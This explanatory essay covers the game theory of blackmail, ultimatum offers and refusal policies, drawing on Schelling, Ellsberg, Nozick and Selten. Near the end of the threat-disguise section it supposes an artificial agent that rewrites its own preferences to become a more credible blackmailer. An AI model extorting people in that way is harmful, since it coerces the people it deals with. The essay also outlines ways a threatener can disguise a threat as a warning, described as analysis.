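# Refusing blackmail and unfair offers: when a commitment not to yield deters extortion

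## Threats, unfair offers and the power to commit

A refusal policy is a rule, fixed before any demand arrives, about which demands its holder will refuse. A government that has announced it pays no ransom for hostages has such a policy, and so does a seller who will not go below a certain price. The reasoning is that extortion takes effort and carries risk, so people who expect to get nothing from it have little reason to start. But if somebody makes the threat anyway, the refuser may suffer the full harm when giving in would have done less harm.

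Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, provides a way to weigh the two against each other. Most of the difficulty appears in two small games, a one-off offer to split some money and a blackmail demand.

### The two games

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter puts up $10 for two players. The proposer offers a split in whole dollars. The responder either accepts, and both take their shares, or refuses, and both get $0. They play once, without haggling. Bargaining theorists call what each side gets if they fail to agree the disagreement point.

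Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, compares the game to an ordinary sale in a town with one used car and one person who wants it. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so any price in between leaves both better off and divides a $3,000 gain between them. A buyer who convincingly refuses to pay more than $5,300 is offering the seller a tenth of that gain, which is equivalent to offering $1 out of $10 in the game.

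The blackmail game has a threatener and a target. The threatener may demand 40 from the target and threaten a harm that the target would count as a loss of 100. Making the threat costs the threatener 1, for the trouble and risk of the approach. Carrying it out costs a further 10. The units could be thousands of dollars; only the proportions matter. The threatener moves first and decides whether to make the threat, then the target pays or refuses, and after a refusal the threatener decides whether to go through with it. (The game takes for granted that the demand is a threat, which in real cases people can dispute.)

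| What happens | Threatener | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target pays | +39 | −40 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener drops it | −1 | 0 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener carries it out | −11 | −100 |

Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he gave in 1959, describes blackmail in much the same form. The victim resists or complies, and the threatener accepts the result or punishes. Ellsberg pointed out that a threat is usually somewhat implausible because carrying it out leaves the threatener worse off, as in the last two rows of the table.

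### Solving the games from the end

Backward induction is the standard way to solve a game in which players take turns. One starts with the last decision, works out what a player who cares only about the payoffs would choose, then moves back a step and treats that choice as known.

In the ultimatum game the responder decides last. A responder offered $1 can either take it or get nothing, so they take it, and they accept any larger offer for the same reason. The proposer can predict this, and so offers $1 and keeps $9. (An offer of $0 leaves the responder indifferent, and this analysis follows the usual convention that the responder then refuses.) Yudkowsky presents this as the conclusion of causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act with the best causal consequences from now on. By the time the responder chooses, the offer has already been made, so refusing it can only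 cost them $1.

In the blackmail game, the last decision comes after the target refuses to pay. The threatener has already spent 1 on the threat and can either stop or spend another 10 to harm the target. Harming the target would not bring in any payment, so the threatener stops. The target can foresee this and refuses, because refusing costs nothing and paying costs 40. The threatener can foresee the refusal, so it does not make a threat that would cost 1 and bring in nothing.

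Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, reached the same result in a more general model. Their threatener cannot bind itself to act after a refusal, so a threat that is costly to carry out extracts no money. They also studied threats that the threatener would profit from carrying out, such as selling a secret to a newspaper. The target of such a threat may pay and still be harmed, because the threatener cannot promise to leave the target alone afterward. In the working-paper version, Shavell and Spier (1996) found that the target pays nothing and the threatener acts if the number of periods is fixed, but that with no final period, a stream of payments can hold the threatener off because it expects more money. This problem does not arise in the blackmail game here, because a threatener who has collected 40 has no reason to spend 10 on doing the damage.

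### Nash equilibrium and subgame-perfect equilibrium

Backward induction gives one answer for each game, but both games also have other Nash equilibria, which are stable in a weaker sense. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. A strategy specifies a player's response to every situation that could arise, including those that never do.

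By this test every split of the $10 is an equilibrium. Take any whole number k from 1 to 10, and suppose the responder plans to accept k dollars or more and refuse anything less, while the proposer plans to offer exactly k. If the proposer offers more, it keeps less. If it offers less, the responder refuses and the proposer gets nothing, which is no better than 10 − k. The responder gets k by accepting the offer and nothing by refusing it. Changing its plan for other offers makes no difference, because the proposer never makes them. So neither player can gain by switching. The remaining split, in which the responder gets $0, is also an equilibrium. The responder accepts everything, the proposer offers nothing, and the responder would still get nothing by refusing.

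An even split is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is a split that gives the responder $9. Both differ from the $1 outcome in how the responder plans to answer offers that are never made. A responder who holds out for $5 plans to refuse $1, but if $1 were offered, carrying out that plan would mean choosing nothing over a dollar.

In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard that rules out such plans. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every player's plan is a best reply from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Backward induction finds these equilibria in games like these two. In the ultimatum game, with the convention about ties, the $9/$1 split is the only subgame-perfect outcome. This describes human behavior poorly, since people in experiments often refuse low offers.

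The blackmail game also has a Nash equilibrium that is not subgame perfect. Suppose the threatener plans to make the threat and carry it out after any refusal, and the target plans to pay. The target does best to pay, since losing 40 is better than losing 100, and the threatener does best to threaten, since it ends up 39 ahead. But this equilibrium depends on the threatener's plan to spend 10 carrying out the threat after a refusal, when doing so would gain it nothing. Subgame perfection rules out such a plan.

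Backward induction therefore protects the target of blackmail but leaves the responder with the smallest possible share. In both games, the threat is empty because carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. The threatener would lose 10 by carrying out the blackmail, and the responder would lose $1 by refusing an offer of $1. Anyone who relies on backward induction for protection against blackmail must also accept that it implies the responder will take a low offer.

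### Who can commit

The analysis so far assumes that the players decide each move when they come to it. Often they can instead commit beforehand, which means restricting their own later choices. A commitment influences other people only if they learn of it and believe it. Adding commitments to the blackmail game changes the outcome, and how it changes depends on who can commit.

Suppose first that only the threatener can commit. It might instruct an agent to do the damage automatically unless the money arrives. The threatener then no longer decides whether to carry out the threat, and the target pays because it would rather lose 40 than 100. The threatener gains 39 and never has to spend the 10 it would have lost by carrying out the threat, so the size of that loss hardly matters. *The Blackmail Equation*, a write-up of a model of Yudkowsky's, gives the example of a blackmailer who threatens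 to reveal an affair between a countess and a baron. Once the blackmailer has credibly committed himself, the countess generally pays, even if he is the baron and the scandal would ruin him too.

Suppose the target commits first to refusing whatever happens, and the threatener can see this. If the threatener makes the threat, it loses 1 if it has kept its freedom to back down and 11 if it has bound itself. It loses nothing by staying silent, so it makes no threat, and the target loses nothing either. The target would have done equally well if nobody could commit to anything. The refusal policy cancels the threatener's advantage and saves the target the 40 it would otherwise have paid.

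Obstinacy helps the target only before the threatener has bound itself, as Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining*. Afterwards, he wrote, it does no good to be "incredulous, or out of town" when the messenger arrives with the threat. A target who waits until then must choose between 40 and 100, and a vow to refuse would only commit it to the worse of the two.

In the remaining case, both sides commit without seeing what the other has done. The target has sworn never to pay, but the threatener does not know this and has already arranged for the harm to follow any refusal. The target refuses the demand and the harm follows. The threatener loses 11 and the target loses 100.

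| Who commits | What happens | Threatener | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Only the threatener | Threat, and the target pays | +39 | −40 |
| The target first, and the threatener sees it | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Both, neither seeing the other's commitment | Refusal, and the threatener does the harm | −11 | −100 |

In the last two rows, the target follows the same rule of never paying, but it loses nothing in one and 100 in the other because the threatener knew different things when it acted. In the last row, the target also loses about nine times as much as the threatener, so a target cannot count on the other side being equally anxious to avoid a clash.

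### Schelling's point about binding oneself

An extra option does no harm to somebody choosing alone, because they can leave it unused. Schelling, an American economist, saw that giving up options can leave a person better off when other people are watching and adjusting to what they expect that person to do. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Decades later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he got the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing examples of it.

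His example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. Claiming that he won't pay more than $16,000 is useless, because the seller knows that he would. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $16,001 would now cost him $21,001 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so his claim is now true. The seller, who still prefers $16,000 to no sale, can only accept that price or lose the sale.

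Schelling then imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding and everyone knows it. If each side also knows the lowest terms the other would accept, whoever makes the first firm offer gets its terms accepted, because the other side's only alternative is no deal. If they bargain by letter, however, both may sign before either letter arrives. They are then bound to incompatible positions, and there is no sale. The last row of the table above shows the blackmail version of this outcome.

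In the ultimatum game, the proposer gets $9 because the rules let the proposer make the first firm offer. If the responder can commit before the offer, and the proposer knows it, the responder has the advantage instead. A responder who will visibly refuse anything under $5 gets $5, and, as Yudkowsky notes, one who will visibly refuse anything under $9 gets $9, because a proposer who reasons causally does best by taking the remaining dollar.

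In the blackmail game, a policy of refusal deters the threatener, provided that the threatener learns of the policy, believes it and sees the payoffs as the table gives them. None of these conditions is guaranteed. Schelling remarked that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves. Ellsberg thought that successful blackmail was an art and lay outside the scope of logic, because the payoffs rest on subjective estimates. When deterrence fails, a target who holds to the policy loses 100, when paying would have cost 40.

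The power to commit that protects a refuser can also let it take the larger share. In the blackmail game, the target's commitment only preserves what the target had before the demand. In the ultimatum game, neither player owns any of the $10 beforehand, so there is no such limit, and the method that secures a responder an even split works just as well for a demand of $9. The proposer can commit too. If both players rush to commit first, which writers on the subject call a commitment race, a proposer committed to offering $1 may meet a responder committed to refusing less than $9, and both get nothing.

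## Deciding which demands count as threats

A target that means to refuse threats has to be able to recognize them. Many ordinary demands have the same form as blackmail: unless you do what I ask, something you dislike will happen. A landlord can tell a tenant to pay rent or move out, and a shopkeeper can tell a customer to pay or go without the goods. Someone who refused every demand of this form would be unable to rent a home or buy groceries.

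### The responsiveness test

One way to tell threats apart from other demands is to ask whether the other side would still do the harmful act if it were certain that the target would never react. If it would not, the demand is a threat, because the act is worth doing only to influence the target. If it would, the announcement is a warning, though the target may still be able to prevent the act by offering something in return. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, similarly describe threats as announcements of a harmful act that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in. Their example is someone who will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market.

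Suppose a blackmailer has compromising photographs. If nobody else wants them and publishing them risks arrest, he gains nothing by publishing once he knows the target will never pay, so his demand is a threat. If a newspaper would pay him well for them and he would happily sell, the same demand is a warning, and he is in effect inviting the target to outbid the newspaper.

A lawsuit filed to force a settlement may also be a threat or not, depending on the plaintiff's chance of winning. Suppose a win would bring the plaintiff 50 and going to trial would cost the plaintiff 20. With a 30% chance of winning, the claim is worth 15 on average. The suit is then a threat, because a plaintiff who knew the defendant would never settle would drop the case. With a 60% chance, the claim is worth 30 and the plaintiff would go to trial regardless, so the suit is not a threat. The defendant may receive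 the same papers in both cases.

Workers who strike for higher pay give up their wages during the strike. If they knew the employer would never raise pay, most strikes would be pointless, so a strike is usually a threat by this test. Workers who say they will leave for better-paid jobs are giving a warning if they would leave even knowing that the employer would never raise pay.

The employer's side of such a dispute is harder to classify. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on an essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick, describes four versions of an employer who announces that the business will close if the workers vote for a union. The first wants to stay open and commits to closing solely to sway the vote, which is a threat. The second would rather close than deal with a union and says so only to inform the workers, which is a warning. The third would also rather close, but makes the announcement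 to sway the vote. The handout marks this case as disputed. Under the responsiveness test it is still a warning, which seems right for workers deciding whether to defy the employer, since defiance will not keep the business open. The fourth has no preference between closing and dealing with a union, and makes the announcement to discourage the workers from voting for one. This is a threat by Nozick's criterion, but the responsiveness test gives no clear answer, because an indifferent employer might or might not close.

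A seller who walks away from a low price is sometimes making a threat. In Yudkowsky's example, the used car is worth $5,000 to the seller, so walking away from $4,500 is better than accepting it and is not a threat. Walking away from $5,300 gives up a gain of $300, which makes sense only if the buyer may come back with more or another buyer may turn up. If the seller is counting on this buyer to come back, the walkout counts as a threat under the test, although most people would call it hard bargaining.

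Much legal punishment is also a threat by this test. Prison keeps dangerous people away from others even if it changes nobody's behavior, but many penalties would be a waste of money if nobody ever responded to them. A lender who repossesses a house, by contrast, usually does so to recover the money, and would do it regardless of how the borrower felt. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann counts criminal prosecution as a "legitimate" threat and says the lines between legitimate threats, extortion and trade are blurred.

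### Where the test breaks down

One weakness of this test is that a harmful act may be meant to influence people other than its target. Kidnappers might kill a hostage whose family will never pay, so that other families will pay. They would do it even if they were certain that this family would not react, so on a narrow reading of the test, their demand counts as a warning. If the test covers everyone the act might influence, the demand correctly counts as a threat. But refusing still would not save the hostage, so classifying the demand correctly does not make refusal safe.

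The test can also classify ordinary trade as a threat. Stuart Armstrong, who tried several times to define blackmail in internet forum posts, gives the example of a baron who rushes to buy a winged sandal so that he can sell it at an inflated price to the countess who owns the other one. The baron has no use for the sandal and would not buy it if he were certain she would never pay. She would much prefer to find it still in the shop. The test therefore classifies his purchase as a threat, even though traders constantly buy things they don't want themselves in the hope of reselling them.

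The main difficulty appears in the ultimatum game. Suppose the proposer offers $4 of $10 and the responder rejects it to push offers up to $5. If the proposer were certain never to offer more, the responder would do better to take the $4. The rejection costs the responder $4 and the proposer $6, and its only purpose is to influence what proposers offer, so it is a threat by the responsiveness test. A proposer who keeps $9 makes no threat by the same test, because a proposer would do the same if the responder never reacted.

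A refusal policy has the same problem. A target that refuses a threatener already committed to carrying out its threat loses 100 instead of 40, and it accepts that loss to influence threateners. If withholding the 40 counts as harming the threatener, the refusal is itself a threat. Withholding it is arguably not a harm, because the money belongs to the target and the threatener had no claim to it, but that argument depends on what each side is entitled to, which is not part of the test.

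*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) raises this problem while discussing an artificial agent that changes its own preferences so that it hates giving in to blackmail. In the paper's example, two players must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. A player who will not settle for less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but it is hard to say how that player differs from one who reasonably asks for $50, or from a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. The responsiveness test deals with the barista, who would keep the coffee anyway because making it costs money. It does not separate the player who demands $80 from the one who asks for $50, because both would be turning down money in order to get more if they held firm.

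Another approach is to ask whether the person receiving a demand would benefit from being known to refuse demands of that kind. A reputation for never paying blackmailers is useful because it attracts fewer of them, whereas a reputation for never paying for coffee would only prevent someone from getting any. This test separates extortion from ordinary trade, but it doesn't separate fair demands from greedy ones, because a proposer would benefit from being known to ignore responders' demands whether they asked for $5 or $9.

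### Nozick's baselines

Philosophers have argued about entitlement and threats since Nozick published his essay "Coercion" in 1969. He compared a proposal with a baseline, which he called the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* treats a proposal as a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline. A robber's victim who keeps her valuables gets hurt, and people who keep their valuables normally don't, so the robber is making a threat. A salesman's customer who doesn't pay gets no vacation, which is normal, so the salesman is making an offer.

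"Expected" can mean what somebody would predict or what morality requires. Nozick illustrated the difference with a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. Relative to what somebody would predict, this is an offer, because refusing leaves the slave no worse off than usual, but relative to what morality requires it is a threat, because the owner should not be beating anybody. When the two baselines disagree, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer, which makes this proposal a threat.

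A threatener can exploit a refusal policy that uses the predictive baseline by harming the target every week, so that the harm becomes the expected course of events and each demand can be presented as an offer of relief. The predictive baseline also turns some ordinary price changes into threats. A second handout from the same course, also titled *Coercion* (2026), describes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is what would happen without the proposer's own contribution. The slave owner's proposal is a threat because there would be no beating without him, while the merchant's is an offer because there would be no goods to buy without him.

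Relying on preferences does not solve the problem either. Michael Gorr argued that if the recipient's preferences determine whether a proposal is a threat when the baselines conflict, they should determine it in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that most people would prefer free electricity, so warning customers that they will be cut off if they don't pay would then count as a coercive threat.

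In Alan Wertheimer's moral account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often means that their rights would be violated. The threat is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This account fits the robber and the slave owner well, but justified coercion, such as law enforcement, is harder to explain this way. David Zimmerman noted in *Coercive Wage Offers* that some defenders of a moral account would want the baseline to reflect overall welfare as well as prior rights.

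Blackmail is hard to classify as a threat using a moral baseline. Peter Westen's *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012) concerns somebody who demands money for keeping a celebrity's embarrassing secret. Publishing the secret may be lawful, and so is selling information, yet most people think the demand should be a crime. If the celebrity has no right to silence, publication leaves her no worse off than she is entitled to be, so under a purely rights-based baseline the demand is an offer. The responsiveness test gives the more natural answer, that the demand is a threat, provided the blackmailer would not otherwise publish.

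These philosophers mostly wanted to settle when coercion is wrong or excuses the person who gives in. The target of a demand has to classify it before deciding whether to comply. Nozick held that no coercion takes place unless the recipient complies, which may be a reasonable use of the word but doesn't help the target classify the demand beforehand.

### Armstrong's default

Armstrong's forum definition is closer to the refuser's problem. He described a game like the blackmail game here, with a default outcome that follows if nobody makes a threat. He counts a threat as extortion if carrying it out would leave the victim worse off than the default, and the other side made it only to get the victim to surrender. A threat alone is not enough, since both sides in a trade constantly threaten to walk away. The demand in the blackmail game clearly meets both conditions.

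Armstrong's definition of extortion depends on the default, and people disagree about defaults. If the default in the ultimatum game is no deal, a responder who rejects $4 leaves the proposer no worse off than the default, so the rejection is bargaining. If the default is that responders accept whatever they are offered, the same rejection is extortion. Armstrong accepted that his definition did not track fairness, and he thought many boycotts in the civil rights movement would count as extortion under some defaults. He also thought that having a default everybody knows mattered more than picking exactly the right one, because people can adjust to a default they know.

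Contracts don't always supply a default. In *semi open thread blackmail*, Armstrong imagined two parties who agree on a car for £100. Black paint costs the maker £1, green costs £150, and the buyer strongly prefers black, so neither party thinks to specify the color. If the maker then demands extra money not to paint the car green, the demand is a threat by the responsiveness test and a departure from what anyone would have predicted. Whether it violates the buyer's rights depends on how one reads the contract.

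A workable rule is to refuse when the other side would do the harm only to get a reaction and is also demanding more than it is entitled to. A blackmailer whose photographs no one else would buy meets both conditions. A state that enforces a just tax meets only the first. If $5 is the fair share of $10, a responder who holds out for $5 also meets only the first, while one who holds out for $9 meets both. People who disagree about the fair share will still classify the same demand differently, and two players who each think the other is being greedy may both end up with nothing.

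### What each mistake costs

Suppose the target in the blackmail game receives a demand for 40 and cannot tell whether it is a threat or a warning. The table shows what the target loses, assuming that payment would prevent the harm.

| The demand is really | Target refuses | Target pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A warning | −100 | −40 |
| A threat the other side is free to drop | 0 | −40, and more demands are likely |
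| A threat the other side has bound itself to carry out | −100 | −40, and more demands are likely |

Refusing a true warning leaves the target 60 worse off than paying would have. Unlike refusing a threat, it generally deters no one, because the other side was going to act anyway. The other side could be, for example, a creditor with a sound claim who would have accepted a modest settlement.

A target who pays in response to an empty threat loses 40, and may lose more later, once other people learn that the target pays. Paying two more demands of the same size would bring the total to 120, more than the harm the first threatener described. How many demands a refusal prevents depends on how likely threateners think they are to be paid.

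If a demand has no effect on later ones, the target can compare the costs directly. Paying costs 40, and refusing costs 100 multiplied by the probability that the harm follows, so refusing is better if that probability is below 40%. A target that has no idea whether it faces a threat or a warning, and puts the chance of harm at one half, would pay. A threatener therefore has good reason to make a threat look like a warning.

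### Disguising a threat

The simplest way to disguise a threat is to lie about motives. The blackmailer claims that a newspaper has offered him a good price, and the target may have no way to check. A more thorough threatener can arrange for the claim to be true when the target hears it.

Suppose that before approaching the target, the blackmailer deposits 15 with an associate, who will return the money only if the target pays or the photographs appear in print. If the target refuses, publishing still costs the blackmailer 10 but gets him 15 back, so he gains 5 by publishing. He can truthfully tell the target that he will publish for his own benefit if he doesn't get the 40. His statement counts as a warning under the responsiveness test if the test is applied at that moment.

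Over the whole plan, though, he has gained nothing by publishing. He paid 1 to make the threat and 10 to publish, and the 15 was his own money. If he had been certain from the start that the target would never pay, he would not have made the deposit. The test therefore has to cover the arrangements made before the demand as well as the final act. A blackmailer who had a real buyer for the photographs before he thought of the target would pass this stricter test.

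The blackmailer could also sell the photographs to someone who does want to publish them, such as the target's election opponent. The opponent gains from publication whatever the target does, so if one looks only at the opponent, the demand that the target withdraw is a warning. To see the threat, the target has to ask why the blackmailer obtained the photographs and how the opponent got them.

Miller and colleagues describe a more radical method. An artificial agent that could rewrite its own preferences might make itself averse to breaking its word, and so become a more believable blackmailer. It would then want to carry out its threats. A target that looked only at the agent's present preferences would conclude that it was not bluffing, but if the agent made the change to extract payments, the demand is still a threat by the stricter test. The target would have difficulty finding out why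 the agent has these preferences, since an agent that had always had them would behave the same way.

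## Calculating whether a refusal policy deters

A target that has correctly identified a demand as a threat still needs to know whether refusing will lead to fewer threats. Threateners stop once their threats lose money on average, and the target gains by refusing only if enough of them stop. In the blackmail game, simple arithmetic is enough to check both conditions.

### The threatener's condition

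Making the threat costs the threatener k. With probability p the target yields and pays the demand, d. Otherwise the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat with probability e, which costs it c. The threatener's average gain is therefore

pd − (1 − p)ec − k.

Threatening does not pay when this is zero or less, which happens when

p ≤ (ec + k) / (d + ec).

The blackmail game has d = 40, c = 10 and k = 1. If the threatener has bound itself to act after any refusal, e = 1 and the right-hand side is 11/50, or 22%. Refusing 78% of the time is then enough. The threatener collects 8.8 on average, spends 7.8 on carrying out threats and 1 on making them, and is left with nothing. (A threatener that expects only to break even is assumed to stay silent.)

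Deterring a larger demand requires a higher refusal rate. The target must refuse 89% of the time to deter a demand of 90, but only about 27% of the time to deter a demand of 5. The required rate is also higher against threateners who seldom carry out their threats, because they lose less on average when refused. If e = 0, a refused threatener loses only the 1 it spent on the approach, so the target must refuse 97.5% of the time, though a target that knew the threat was empty would refuse every time anyway.

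The p in the formula is the threatener's estimate, which may differ from what the target intends. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes a 1983 model in which terrorists estimate what a government will concede based on governments' past concessions. A target that used to pay may therefore keep receiving threats for some time after it decides to stop paying.

### The target's condition

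Suppose a target that always pays would receive ten demands of 40 over some period, for a total loss of 400. If it always refuses and the threateners always carry out their threats, it loses 100 per threat, so it loses the same 400 from only four threats. Refusing is therefore better only if it reduces the number of threats to below 40% of what paying would attract. Each refusal loses the target 60 more than paying would, so it has to prevent more than one and a half later demands of 40 on average.

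The required reduction in threats depends on how large the harm is relative to the demand. If the harm were 1,000 and the demand still 40, refusal would have to eliminate more than 96% of threats. The required reduction also depends on how often threateners follow through. If the harm is 100 and they act after half of refusals, the target loses 50 on average per refusal, so refusing is better if it attracts fewer than 80% as many threats as paying would. If they act after fewer than 40% of refusals, the target loses less by refusing even if it deters nobody.

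A target can also refuse some of the time. The table shows what happens when the threatener knows the refusal rate and always carries out its threat.

| How often the target refuses | Threatener's average gain from a threat | Does it threaten? | Target's average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 39 | Yes | 40 |
| 50% | 14 | Yes | 70 |
| 77% | 0.5 | Yes | 86.2 |
| 78% | 0 | No | 0 |
| Always | −11 | No | 0 |

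Refusing half the time is worse for the target than always paying, because the threats continue and half of them end in harm. The target's loss rises with the refusal rate until that rate reaches 78%, then drops to zero. Real threateners have different costs and would give up at different refusal rates, so the change would be more gradual. But a target that occasionally refuses on principle may be adding to its losses while deterring hardly anyone.

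In the table, the target gains nothing by refusing more than 78% of the time. If a threat arrives by mistake, a target that refuses exactly 78% of the time loses 86.8 on average, compared with 100 if it always refuses. But refusing exactly 78% of the time leaves no margin for error. If carrying out the threat costs the threatener 5 instead of 10, the threatener makes an average profit of 3.9 against this target. A target that is unsure of the threatener's costs therefore has reason to refuse more often than the formula requires.

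### Ellsberg's critical risk

Ellsberg approached the problem from the position of somebody who has already received a threat. His 1959 lecture opened with a bank robbery in New York, which Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, retells. A "little old lady" passed a teller a note saying that the glass in front of her held acid and that two men were with her. The teller handed over $3,420. (She dropped the bag on the sidewalk outside, and ran away when somebody tried to give it back.)

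The teller had to judge how likely the robber was to carry out the threat in the note. Ellsberg called the probability of punishment at which a victim is indifferent between resisting and complying the "critical risk". Casselman illustrates it with a victim who loses nothing by resisting successfully, 20 by complying, and 100 by resisting and being punished. The critical risk is then 20/100, or 20%, and the victim should comply if the risk is higher. In the blackmail game the critical risk is 40%, which is the break-even figure for a single demand.

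A threatener therefore only has to make its threat plausible enough, not certain. Ellsberg listed four ways to do this: the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, leave the target unsure which action is rational for the threatener, or be or appear irrational.

A threatener that can choose how firmly to bind itself benefits from keeping its chance of acting just above the critical risk. Suppose it arranges to act after 41% of refusals. A target that takes each demand separately still pays, but the threatener now loses an average of 4.1 per refusal instead of 10. By the threatener's condition, a target with a refusal policy must refuse about 88% of demands to deter this threatener, compared with 78% for one that always acts.

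*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) applied the idea of critical risk to nuclear war. The Soviet critical risk was the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking first and waiting. Ellsberg wanted the United States to raise this risk by making its retaliatory forces less vulnerable, for example by putting missiles on submarines. Soviet leaders would then prefer to wait unless they were very sure an attack was coming, so an ambiguous warning would be less dangerous. A target of blackmail can raise its own critical risk by reducing the threatened harm. If the harm is 50, the target should refuse a demand of 40 unless the blackmailer is more than 80% likely to carry out the threat.

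Ellsberg's calculation covers only a single demand. If paying leads to one more demand of 40 and refusing does not, yielding costs 80 and the critical risk rises to 80%. If paying leads to two more, the target should refuse even if the harm is certain. Two people who face the same threat and agree on how likely it is to be carried out may therefore respond differently because only one of them expects more demands after paying.

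### When refusers look like payers

So far the threatener has known its target's policy. Often, though, it knows only roughly what share of similar targets pay. The p in its calculation is then that share, and one target's resolve to refuse hardly changes it.

Suppose a threatener that always carries out its threats faces 100 firms it cannot tell apart. If 50 of the firms have decided to refuse, the threatener still gains 14 on average from each threat, so it threatens all of them. Each payer loses 40 and each refuser loses 100, so the refusers are worse off than if they had paid, and they have deterred no threats. The threats stop only when 78 of the firms refuse, and then the 22 payers are as safe as the refusers.

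Refusal in such a group is a public good, because everybody benefits whether or not they helped to provide it. A firm that joined 50 refusers would lose an extra 60 and protect nobody. If 77 firms already refuse, one more refuser would save the group 8,620, but a firm has to know that it would be the 78th. The group can therefore settle into two stable patterns. If everybody pays, no firm gains by refusing alone. If exactly 78 firms refuse, none of them gains by switching to paying, because the threats would start again.

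Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?*, by Dey and Lahiri, models a choice in which paying restores the files quickly but strengthens the attacker and makes a future attack more likely. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* extends the reasoning to several firms over many periods, where each firm's decision to pay raises the risk to all of them. Dey, who co-wrote both papers, said in the University of Kansas' *Corporate victims of ransomware may make matters worse by paying attackers* that a victim who pays is "encouraging hackers to come back, not just for you but for everyone else". A firm that counts only its own losses will leave out most of that harm. Both papers examine whether governments should intervene, perhaps by banning payment.

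If threateners can recognize which firms refuse, those firms get the protection themselves and have a much better reason to refuse. Firms that still pay may then face more threats, because a threatener who can approach only so many targets will concentrate on them. Sandler and Arce describe a similar effect when countries spend money on guarding against terrorism. Each country makes itself a harder target and pushes some attacks abroad, so countries acting separately can spend too much on protection. Terrorists also switch methods. After airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, hijackings gave way to kidnappings.

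### When carrying out a threat is profitable

The threatener's condition treats carrying out a threat purely as a loss, but a threatener with many potential victims may see it as a way to convince the others. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical extorter with twenty targets. If one resists, the extorter carries out the threat and the other nineteen see that it was serious, so the extorter might even hope that somebody resists.

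In the blackmail game, making and carrying out the one threat costs the extorter 11, and it collects 760 if the other nineteen targets then pay 40 each. Let b be the extra money the extorter collects from later victims because it carried out a threat. Carrying out a threat then costs it c − b instead of c. If b is 5, the target has to refuse about 87% of the time to deter an extorter that always carries out its threats. If b is more than 11, which is only a little over a quarter of one later payment, the extorter profits even from threatening a target that is certain to refuse, so no refusal rate will deter it.

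Carrying out a threat is valuable as an example only if other potential victims learn of it and might be persuaded to pay. If they have already decided to refuse whatever happens, b falls to zero and the ordinary condition applies again. The same is true if the threat is carried out in secret. But the target usually can't control what other potential victims decide or whether they learn of the threat, so its own refusal policy may be useless unless they adopt one too.

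### Threateners who do not respond

A refusal policy won't deter threateners who have never heard of it, don't believe it, or are too angry or confused to weigh the consequences. The target can include these people in its calculation. Suppose that it loses 40 each time it pays and 100 each time a threat is carried out, and that paying would attract ten threats, three of them from people no policy would deter. If refusal stops the other seven, the target loses 300 instead of 400, and the policy is worth having. If five of the ten can't be deterred, it loses 500 by refusing and would do better to pay everyone.

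A threatener's mistaken belief can do as much damage as indifference to the costs. If the target never pays but the threatener thinks it pays 30% of the time, the threatener expects to gain 4 and makes the threat, and both sides lose.

If a target pays the threateners who cannot be deterred and refuses the rest, the others can get paid by seeming undeterrable. Ellsberg had this in mind when he listed the appearance of irrationality among the threatener's techniques. This exception is safe only if the target can recognize undeterrable threateners by something that a calculating threatener would find hard to fake.

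### Selten's model of kidnapping

The economist who introduced subgame perfection also built a model in which a little irrationality makes a threat effective. Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, considered a kidnapper and the hostage's family. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate it as follows:

1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage and, if he does, announces a ransom demand.
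2. The family offers some amount between nothing and the full demand.
3. The kidnapper may lose his temper and kill the hostage. The probability of this is a × (1 − offer/demand), where a is a number between 0 and 1. It is zero if the family offers everything and a if it offers nothing.
4. If he keeps his temper, he chooses calmly between taking the offer and killing the hostage.
5. The police catch him with probability q, whatever he did. If they catch him after a release, the family gets its money back and he suffers a loss of X.

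The family loses W if the hostage dies. Killing the hostage brings the kidnapper no money and can only make his punishment worse, so in step 4 he always takes the offer. The family therefore has only his temper to fear, but each increase in the offer makes an outburst less likely. The family pays in full as long as the demand is no more than

aW / ((1 + a)(1 − q)).

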